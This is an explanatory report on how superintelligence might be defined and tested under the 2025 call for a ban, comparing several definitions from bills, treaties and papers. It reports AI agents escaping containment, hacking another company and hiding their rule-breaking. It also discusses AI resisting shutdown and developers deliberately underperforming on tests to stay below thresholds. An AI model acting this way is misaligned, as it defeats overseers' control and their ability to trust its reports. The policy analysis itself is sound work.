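# Defining superintelligence and judging whether it can be built safely and controllably

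## What superintelligence is and where the two conditions come from

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that substantially outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it cannot draft a contract, design a vaccine trial or persuade a reluctant buyer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute, a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from powerful technologies since 2014, published the one-sentence statement as a petition. A regulator who wanted to use it as a rule would have to define its terms, some of which have a long history.

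### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The idea is nearly as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

The statistician I. J. Good turned this expectation into an argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The argument gives reason to expect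 that improvement could continue without human engineers, but it doesn't establish how fast. The speed depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find and how long it takes to build and test the next machine.

Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He guessed that the first one would use vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's AI, but he declined to predict how later machines, designed by other machines, would work. In a passage reproduced by Gizmodo, he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The demand for control therefore dates from 1965 at the latest, although Good expected the machine to explain how to meet it.

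The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he predicted the imminent creation of entities with "greater-than-human intelligence" and listed several routes to it, including large computer networks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence more strictly, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgment and dealing with people. He left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it is made of, so it could be cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They accomplish things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not regard them as intellects, and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

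Bostrom defined superintelligence so that he could estimate when it would arrive. He multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5 × 10³ synapses each, 10² signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get an upper bound of roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second on the brain's processing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴, working from the retina. Bostrom extrapolated the growth of computer speed and expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He treated software as a separate problem, and argued that superhuman AI would come within the first third of the 21st century.

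In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom required a superintelligence to outperform humans by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest", but he no longer compared it with the best human brains, as he had in 1998. A system that far exceeded the typical adult at nearly everything but trailed the leading specialist in each field would therefore satisfy a loose reading of the 2014 definition and fail the 1998 one.

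### AGI, alignment and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. Many writers treat it as the stage before superintelligence. If Good was right, that stage could be short, because an AI that does AI research as well as people can help build its own successor.

Alignment means that an AI has the goals and values its developers or users intend. If a hospital asks an AI to raise its survival rate and the AI turns away the sickest patients, it has competently pursued the wrong goal. Alignment gets harder as the range of human values the system must respect grows, because its developers have to convey all of them, including those nobody thought to write down.

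A system is controllable if humans can oversee, correct and shut it down, whatever its goals. The hospital's system is misaligned but controllable, because the staff notice the refusals and switch it off. An AI might also have exactly the goals its developers want and still be impossible to stop, in which case safety depends entirely on the developers having got those goals right. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Many researchers expect a superintelligent machine to resist being switched off or changed, because either would prevent it from achieving its present goals. The computer scientist Yann LeCun disagrees, arguing that such machines will have no built-in desire to preserve themselves.

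### The 2025 statement and its signatories

The statement became public on 22 October 2025, the same day Nolan (2025) reported it in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. In one sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before two conditions are met: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in".

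Only the paragraph of context above the sentence defines superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It adds that many leading companies aim to build such AI within the coming decade, and it lists the signatories' concerns, which range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction. The statement's stated purpose is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

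The signatories span an unusually wide political range. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch release on the institute's website, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, a papal adviser on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* counted five Nobel laureates among them. Several people with the most direct influence over the technology did not sign, including, according to Gizmodo, the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, as well as Elon Musk and the White House's AI adviser David Sacks.

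The Future of Life Institute had collected almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October 2025, and the total on its own list has since reached 134,015. That is more than four times the 31,810 listed in its *FLI Open Letters* for the March 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute checks signatures by email verification, spam filters and human review, so the total is decent evidence of public interest, but it is weak evidence of what scientists think because anyone may sign.

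The 2023 letter had a date and a technical limit, and Silicon Valley ignored it, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted. A second letter, from the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, was a single sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no measures. Altman and Amodei signed that one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, placed it between the two in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He read it narrowly, as a demand that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under anything like present conditions. On that reading, most AI development would continue.

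### What the sentence requires

The statement makes scientific consensus and public buy-in necessary for lifting the ban, but nothing in its wording makes them sufficient. A legislature could keep the prohibition after both conditions were met, say because it feared mass unemployment, without departing from the text. Hardin paraphrased the demand as a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", which differs from the statement in two ways. "Until" suggests that the ban ends once the conditions hold. The paraphrase also makes the test whether the technology is safe, whereas the statement makes it whether scientists agree. Scientists might agree and be mistaken, or go on disagreeing about a design that was in fact safe.

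The consensus must be that development "will be done" safely, which requires a forecast of how developers will behave as well as a judgment that a safe method exists. If researchers published a reliable method for building a controllable superintelligence, but it doubled the cost and one of five competing companies was likely to skip it, scientists could agree that superintelligence can be built safely and still deny that it will be. An expert on neural networks has no special authority on that second point, which depends on commercial pressure, laboratory security and whether anyone enforces the rules.

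Because the ban covers development as well as release, nobody may build a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. The evidence has to come from weaker systems, from theory, or from some arrangement for research that the statement does not mention. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, pressed this point in the exchange that Mowshowitz recorded. Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet about a plain "we shouldn't do this ever", but a ban "until proven safe" troubled him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. "Until proven safe" is Ball's phrase. The statement asks for consensus, which is a lower bar than proof, but the same difficulty remains.

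The drafters also did not define "broad", "safely" or "controllably", and the signatories do not all mean the same thing by them. In the launch release, Bengio wanted systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or malicious use. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low but nonzero risk. Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. A design with a small but known chance of catastrophe might meet Mowshowitz's standard but would fail Bengio's. Because the statement joins "safely" and "controllably" with "and", an AI that everybody trusts but nobody can switch off does not qualify.

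Whether these gaps are a fault depends on what the sentence is for. Ball argued that putting it into practice would force a choice between two bad outcomes. Without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but with coordination, a global body would gain essentially unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Both have a point. Tegmark's example shows that a petition can succeed with undefined terms, but inspectors need definitions to enforce a law, and child labour laws eventually had to specify an age.

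### From petition to legislation

In 2026 superintelligence became a practical concern for companies and governments. Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta to give billions of people a personal "superintelligence", according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026), though a company may use the word for products that fall well short of Bostrom's definitions. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted Meta's chief as warning that superintelligence "is arriving". Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic think automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, as Good had argued. Legislators in the US and Britain responded, as Perrigo (2026) described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Senator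 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban in September, which would be permanent, with no conditions for lifting it, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In Britain more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government answered that a ban is not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The White House chose voluntary safety commitments instead, in an accord on "super intelligence" covered by IBTimes UK's *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Pact as 'President of the Unites States'* (2026).

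Anyone who has to apply the two conditions, whether a minister, a regulator or a court, must answer these questions, and in this order, because each answer depends on the ones before it:

1. Which definition of superintelligence applies, and with which humans does it compare the AI?
2. What tests would show that a particular system meets the definition?
3. Since the ban covers development, what measurable line should stop a developer before a superintelligence exists?
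4. What do "safe" and "controllable" require, and how much risk is acceptable?
5. How good is the evidence that a planned system would meet those requirements, and that its developers would keep to them?
6. Do the relevant scientists agree, and is their agreement broad and independent enough to count?
7. Do both conditions now hold, who has the authority to declare it, and should the ban then end?

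## Choosing a definition that a regulator could apply

The 2025 statement would ban AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Other definitions in use range from much stricter to so loose that they arguably cover AI already on sale. A regulator choosing among them needs to know which systems each definition would cover by mistake, which dangerous systems it would miss, and whether anyone could apply it before harm occurs.

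The statement uses a performance definition, which compares an AI's results on tasks with those of humans. So does OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which, according to The Decoder, describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar, requiring AI to do better than large groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

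A power definition describes what an AI could bring about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty's definition covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft British law by the campaign group ControlAI, covers AI that could neutralise or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

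Two American proposals use both performance and power to define superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, lists three traits, all of which a system must have to count as a superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their planned bill, gives two tests, and a system has to meet only one. In the table, the trigger is the fact that brings a system within the definition.

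| Definition | Comparison group | Margin | Breadth | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | All humans | "Significantly" better | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Better results |
| OpenAI | The smartest humans, with AI help | Any | Not stated | Better results |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large, coordinated groups of experts | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Better results |
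| Scher and colleagues | Humanity, as an opponent | Enough to win | Whatever the plan requires | Ability to destroy humanity |
| ControlAI | British forces, government, intelligence services and police | Enough to seriously damage national security | None required | Ability to neutralise, displace or evade those authorities |
| S. 2938 | Humans, not further described | Equal or better | Most domains or tasks | That performance, plus long autonomous operation, plus self-modification that could escape control |
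| Sanders and Casar | Humans, not further described | Equal or better | "A broad range" of domains or tasks | That performance, or ability to disempower humanity |

### Which humans the AI has to beat

"All humans" in the 2025 statement can mean each person individually or all of them working together. Nobody can design a modern airliner alone, but companies with thousands of engineers do it. An AI that outperformed each of those engineers at their own job but could not manage a ten-year project would be a superintelligence on the first reading but not on the second.

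Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, applies the word "superintelligence" to collectives. In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, and that people should picture a collective, self-regulating system instead of a machine acting by itself. None of the legal drafts in the table would outlaw companies or universities, because they all apply only to AI. But Weyl's view does show how much harder it is to outperform a group than any of its members, so the largest single decision in a performance definition is whether AI must outperform an individual or a group.

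Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with humans as a group, meaning the best result that people recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of ideal size. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for stopping short of AGI, also reserves the word "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms collective human expertise.

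Fixing the tools at 2010, as that illustration does, keeps the human standard from rising as technology improves. People with better tools can do more. Without a fixed date, in the extreme case, humans could meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and then handing it the task, so no machine could ever count as better than they are.

As a legal threshold, however, the group standard has two serious faults. The first is that nobody can run the comparison, because employing 20,000 experts for ten years at $100,000 a year each would cost $20 billion for one problem. Evaluators would instead have to give the AI problems that whole research fields had failed to solve. That works in mathematics, which has famous unsolved problems and proofs that evaluators can check, but it works badly for diplomacy or management, which have few agreed problems and no proofs.

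The definition would cover hardly anything by mistake, but a regulator who used it would also probably act too late. An AI as good as the best individual in every field, running in thousands of copies, could be extremely dangerous well before it outdid an entire scientific discipline. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They wanted to study how AI might develop after AGI, so they did not need a sharp threshold.

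OpenAI's comparison group is smaller but harder to pin down, because it depends on which AI the humans may use. If they may use the system under test, they can always copy its answer, so the system can at best tie with a sensible team. Genewein and colleagues call such a tie "human obsolescence", the point at which adding a large group of people to a system makes virtually no difference. They rejected it as a definition partly because it might set the bar much higher still. If the humans may use only last year's AI, each new generation is compared with a stronger group than the one before. A company could then release steadily more capable systems and never meet the definition, because none of them beats people equipped with its predecessor by much.

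The quoted definition also doesn't require a system to be capable across many tasks. Top chess engines gain little or nothing from a human partner, so they would qualify on a literal reading. OpenAI presumably means general systems, but an inspector could not enforce an unstated requirement. The comparison with assisted humans is still useful because it is closer to how people now work. A regulator could keep it by specifying the tools those humans would use, such as the software on sale in a given year.

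An older scheme from Google DeepMind sets out five levels of AI by comparing the machine with individual people. Lord Tarassenko called it the best definition available in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026). Level 1 corresponds to an unskilled person, and at level 5 the AI outperforms every human. The scheme also separates narrow systems from general ones, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. Levels suit a legislature that wants to impose lighter duties on less capable systems. Tarassenko wanted ministers to consult on rules for the step from level 1 to level 2, and thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable.

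### How much better, and at how many tasks

"Significantly" could mean that an advantage is too large to be due to chance, or that it is large enough to matter. With enough trials, an evaluator can show that even a very small advantage is not due to chance, so a regulator also has to state how large the advantage must be.

Requiring the same lead over humans on every task won't work, because some tasks leave little room to do better. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* reports an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that many tasks contain a high "irreducible error", so nobody should expect large superhuman leaps in fields such as geopolitical forecasting or persuasion. Suppose the best forecasters predict a certain kind of election correctly 72 times in 100, and chance events prevent anyone from doing better than 75. A rule that covered only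 machines with a ten-point lead on every task would then exempt every possible machine. The regulator could instead require the AI to close a fixed share of the gap between the best human result and the best possible one, though for most tasks nobody knows the best possible result.

Breadth is also hard to specify, because some tasks matter more to safety than others. Coverage is the share of task types on which an AI beats the comparison group by the required margin. Suppose one system wins by a wide margin on 95 of 100 task types and loses on five, while a second wins narrowly on all 100. If "essentially all" means 95 per cent coverage and "significantly" means a wide margin, only the first is a superintelligence. Whether that is the right result depends on which five tasks the first system loses. Losing at poetry and wine tasting would hardly reduce the danger, but losing at long-term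 planning might reduce it a great deal.

Someone might hope to avoid such choices with a single measure of general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues draw on one, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task environment, V is the reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Simpler tasks weigh more, so a task with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. The score shows that intelligence can lie on a continuum that extends far above the human level. However, no regulator could use it, because no general procedure can compute K and nearly all the tasks in the sum are of no interest to people. An average would also let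 strength at some tasks offset weakness at others, which the wording "essentially all" rules out.

Developers could exploit any definition that requires broad ability. A company might train its system to perform badly at a tenth of the listed tasks to stay below the threshold, then restore the missing skills after the inspection. S. 2938 and the definition from Sanders and Casar guard against this by including AI that someone could "easily" modify to qualify. The 2025 statement has no such clause, and a law based on it would need one.

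The statement also doesn't mention copies. If an inspector tests one copy of a program and finds it slightly worse than a good engineer, the inspector may learn little about what ten thousand copies could do by dividing the work. Genewein and colleagues accept that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. The question is already practical. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. A definition for regulators should count all the copies that can work together as one system.

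Even with these repairs, the 2025 statement's definition would cover some systems that many people would consider harmless, such as a machine that answers questions brilliantly but cannot take any action. It would also leave out a system that excels at hacking, weapons design and deception but is mediocre at teaching and composing music. Evaluators could apply the definition to a finished system before release, by comparing its results on tasks with people's, but they could not apply it before development, which is what the statement would ban.

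### Defining superintelligence by what it could do to people

Definitions based on power avoid lists of tasks. A system that could overthrow a government is dangerous however well it does other things, and a regulator who fears that outcome can name it directly. In their introduction, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by performance, as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In the treaty's operative article, they instead define it by the ability to plan and "successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

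Almost nothing harmless could meet this test. But it excludes many systems that governments would want to stop, such as an AI that could kill a billion people but not everyone, or one that could take permanent control of a single country. Read literally, it also excludes an AI that could rule humanity indefinitely but not destroy it, though an AI that could do the first could probably do the second.

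Nobody can directly test whether an AI meets the definition, because only the catastrophe itself would fully demonstrate it. The treaty's drafters cite the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for forbidding a technology before it spreads. That ban also defines the technology by its effect, covering lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. But engineers can calculate, without blinding anyone, what a beam of a given power and wavelength does to a retina. No comparable calculation can predict humanity's fate from an AI's test scores, because the outcome depends on what the AI attempts and how people respond.

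Scher and colleagues deal with this by requiring the treaty's parties to assume that a developer is aiming at superintelligence if it trains an AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits. Nobody then has to prove what the finished system could do. The first article also forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. The definition therefore states the treaty's purpose, while enforcement relies on measurable limits on training.

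ControlAI's draft sets a much lower threshold than extinction. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the listed authorities. These verbs cover very different levels of capability, since neutralising an army takes immense power but many criminals circumvent the police. The draft also counts as AI any system that adapts in ways its developers did not fully specify, so a specialised hacking program that could disable a military communications network might meet the test even if it could do nothing else. It is debatable whether a law on superintelligence should cover that program. It should if the aim is to protect the state, but then "superintelligence" is a misleading name for what the law prohibits.

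The list of authorities also omits Parliament, the courts and the bodies that run elections, so a prosecutor would have to argue that an AI able to corrupt an election had thereby subverted the government. An AI that could overpower a small neighbouring state but not Britain would fall outside the definition.

Because power is relative to an opponent, an AI can start or stop meeting such a definition without changing. It might be able to disable the police in March but not in June, after they had repaired their software. The definition follows the actual danger, but a developer cannot know whether a system is legal without knowing how well the armed forces and intelligence services defend themselves, which they keep secret. Government evaluators with security clearance could make a better estimate from the AI's skill at hacking, deception and acquiring resources, but they would still be inferring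 from separate skills how a struggle that nobody had observed would turn out.

Combining a power definition with the 2025 statement's conditions creates a further problem. Suppose engineers build a machine clever enough to destroy humanity and surround it with safeguards that reliably stop it. If the regulator takes the safeguards into account, the machine cannot destroy humanity, so it is not a superintelligence and the ban does not apply. A developer who believed in its own safeguards could go ahead without waiting for any scientific consensus. If the regulator disregards the safeguards, the ban applies, and scientists can debate whether the safeguards make the machine controllable. The conditions affect the outcome only under the second approach, so a law that used a power definition would have to require evaluators to judge the system as if its safeguards had failed.

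### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for power over intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticise the whole idea of superintelligence, make the most developed argument for putting power ahead of intelligence. They regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. According to Basis Point Insight's summary, they consider power the crucial variable when analysing risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans have become vastly more powerful over the past few thousand years, with roughly the same brains, because they acquired tools and institutions. AI extends that process as another tool. In their view, an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do, and its score on an intelligence test is a poor guide to either. Kapoor adds in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have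 any effect in the world. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan predicts that most human work will eventually consist of specifying tasks and controlling AI.

This resembles the reasoning behind the treaty and the British draft but leads to a different policy. In those texts, power is a capacity of the AI that a developer creates in the laboratory, so the remedy is to stop development. For Narayanan and Kapoor, power comes mostly from an AI's position in the world, so the remedy is to limit its access and keep people in charge. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they therefore oppose such intervention and propose measures that make society more resilient.

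The disagreement is about whether an AI can acquire power that nobody chose to give it. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that it can, at least on a small scale. OpenAI chose to run the agents, but nobody chose to let them attack another company. According to Axios, the agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. The episode doesn't show that an AI could overpower a state, which is a far larger step than breaking into one company, but it does undermine the assumption that a system's power stays within the permissions people grant it.

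A separate weakness of the argument from irreducible error is that such error limits how well an AI can do a task once, but not how often or how fast. An AI that was no better than a gifted campaigner at persuading one voter could still talk to ten million voters on the same evening. Genewein and colleagues list speed, perfect copying and the rapid sharing of experience among the advantages that grow with computing power. Many small advantages of this kind might add up to decisive power without a wide margin on any single task. A performance definition that measured only quality would overlook them, which is a good reason to measure speed and cost as well.

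*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the two critics on the forum LessWrong, grants that benchmarks often fail to measure real usefulness and that institutions adopt technology slowly, but it holds that AI might do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human. The speed of adoption matters most to a regulator. If adoption stays slow, officials will have years to watch how much power AI systems acquire. If AI itself speeds up adoption, a rule that applies only once AI systems have acquired power could take effect too late to be used.

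### The two American bills

S. 2938 defines superintelligence by three traits, and a system must have all of them to qualify. It must be able to work autonomously and effectively for long stretches on broad objectives, and to match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks. It must also have the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

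The performance requirement is modest on its own. Genewein and colleagues use almost the same test, median human performance on most cognitive tasks, for AGI. The definition therefore relies mainly on autonomy and self-modification to separate superintelligence from lesser AI. These two requirements exclude the brilliant question-answering machine that the 2025 statement would cover. They might also exclude a machine that could defeat its overseers by persuasion or hacking alone, without changing itself. Evaluators can measure how long an AI works unaided, but because the definition uses "potentially" and "could plausibly", they would have to rely largely on their own judgment to assess self-modification.

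Requiring three traits also gives evaluators more chances to make an error. If they recognise each trait nine times in ten when it is present, and their mistakes are independent, they will recognise all three in only about 73 of every 100 systems that have them. That error rate is tolerable in the bill because meeting the definition doesn't make a system illegal. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and whether a developer must take part depends on the computing power used in training. Officials would use the definition to decide what to look for and report to Congress.

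Sanders and Casar reused some of this wording, but their first alternative requires neither autonomy nor self-modification, and they changed "most domains" to "a broad range". *Keep the Future Human* describes general-purpose AI at average human level as a weak form of AGI, three steps below what the essay calls superintelligence. Under the Sanders–Casar summary, which sets the lowest performance bar in the table, the same system could be an illegal superintelligence. The consequences are also among the heaviest, with up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" for violations, and a new federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

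Current systems come close enough to that bar to make this a practical concern. OpenAI notes in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI can outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, though it remains uneven and has serious weaknesses. This unevenness is a strong argument that a system does not outperform everyone at essentially everything, but a weak argument that it does not match humans across a broad range.

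The second alternative in the summary covers AI that could disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the American government. This covers a case the treaty misses, since an AI can disempower people without destroying them. But "undermining" is far weaker than "overthrowing", and a program that spread convincing forgeries during an election might qualify. Because a system has to meet only one of the alternatives, the definition is less likely to miss a dangerous system but more likely to ban a harmless one. If each test independently flags one harmless system in 20 by mistake, the two together flag nearly one in ten.

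The final wording may be tighter. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and Axios reported then that they had not released its full text. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's Senate office that day, calls it "forthcoming legislation". The office's descriptions of the bill also differ. A statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary requires them only to match it. According to the statement, the bill would outlaw systems that can subvert shutdown commands, but in the summary the agency supervises the removal of that ability. A system with average human abilities that evades shutdown could be subject to a repair order under one description and a ban under the other.

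### Whether the term is too vague to ban

A definition of superintelligence based on performance doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. If an AI beats people at each of several hundred different tasks, nobody has to decide how the tasks combine into an overall intelligence. This avoids an objection from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argues on his site The Technium that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. He is right that no single scale ranks a chess engine, a nurse and a novelist, and his objection does count against any rule that contains only the words "smarter than humans".

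The British government has raised a milder version of the objection. When Lord Hunt asked about plans to regulate superintelligent AI, the minister Baroness Lloyd replied that its definition, and whether anyone can achieve it, are the "subject of ongoing debate", according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Peers offered different definitions in a debate three days later, also recorded in Hansard. Lord Strasburger spoke of AI "far superior to the best human brains", Lord Tarassenko preferred the five levels, and the Bishop of Hereford suggested the ability to learn, understand and think logically much better than people can. Parliament would therefore have to choose a definition, as it does whenever it defines a new offence, but the disagreement isn't evidence that no definition would work.

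Defenders of a ban can point out that law often relies on broad standards. British law judges dangerous driving by comparing the driver with a competent and careful one, not by listing dangerous manoeuvres. Under ControlAI's draft, developers are similarly reckless if they take a substantial risk of producing a superintelligence when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. The court must consider whether they could foresee the risk and whether they ignored warnings or test results. A prosecutor can therefore win a recklessness case without proving that a superintelligence ever existed.

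The comparison with driving holds only in part. Courts have decided thousands of cases about bad driving, and each decision makes the next easier to predict, but they have never decided one about superintelligence. They also judge drivers after the event, when the harm is limited and known. Vagueness matters more when the penalty is severe. ControlAI's draft allows life imprisonment, and courts in the United States can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand. Vagueness is therefore a strong objection to a bare criminal ban on "superintelligence", but a much weaker one to a licensing system, in which developers must apply before they build and the regulator can settle doubtful cases in advance.

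A regulator could reduce the vagueness further by combining the better parts of the existing texts. The main test for superintelligence would be whether an AI substantially outperforms the best individual experts, equipped with software from a fixed year, on nearly all of a published list of cognitive tasks. The regulator would count speed as well as quality, treat cooperating copies as one system, and assess the AI with any changes that someone could easily make to it. Individual experts are a better comparison group than large organisations because evaluators can recruit them and because an AI would meet the definition sooner. The drawback is that the law would cover some systems that pose little danger.

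A separate test of an AI's power would cover systems that could overpower the state if their safeguards failed, even if they were poor at other things. Officials could only infer whether a system met this test, so the test is better suited to deciding when they may halt and investigate a project than to defining a criminal offence.

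## Testing whether a system outperforms humans on essentially all tasks

To test whether an AI meets a performance definition, evaluators must list the types of task, choose the people to compare the AI with, decide how large a lead counts, sample tasks, score the results and calculate coverage. Their choices at any of these steps can change whether the AI is judged to meet the definition.

The industry has not agreed on a test even for AGI, a much lower bar than superintelligence. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to contain a clause that would take effect if AGI was achieved.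 According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the clause has been replaced by a fixed term, which does not depend on a test of capability.

### Listing the task types

In theory, evaluators could avoid choosing tasks by using the Legg–Hutter score, which covers every task environment that a computer can simulate. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. The score also sensibly ranks the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that records which actions led to rewards, because chess is a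 single environment with a tiny weight.

Nobody can calculate the score, because nobody can calculate K in general. To prove that a 500-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, an evaluator would have to show that no shorter program produces the same description. Some shorter programs never stop running, and no general method can identify them all. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable. It suggests favouring environments that a computer can simulate quickly over those with short descriptions.

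*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) identifies two more faults. First, K depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language of the descriptions, so changing the language could reverse the ranking of two AIs. Legg and Hutter had answered that such a change alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, usually a small one, but K is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. Second, environments with descriptions of 100 bits or less determine the score almost completely. Running a hospital takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so it would barely affect the score.

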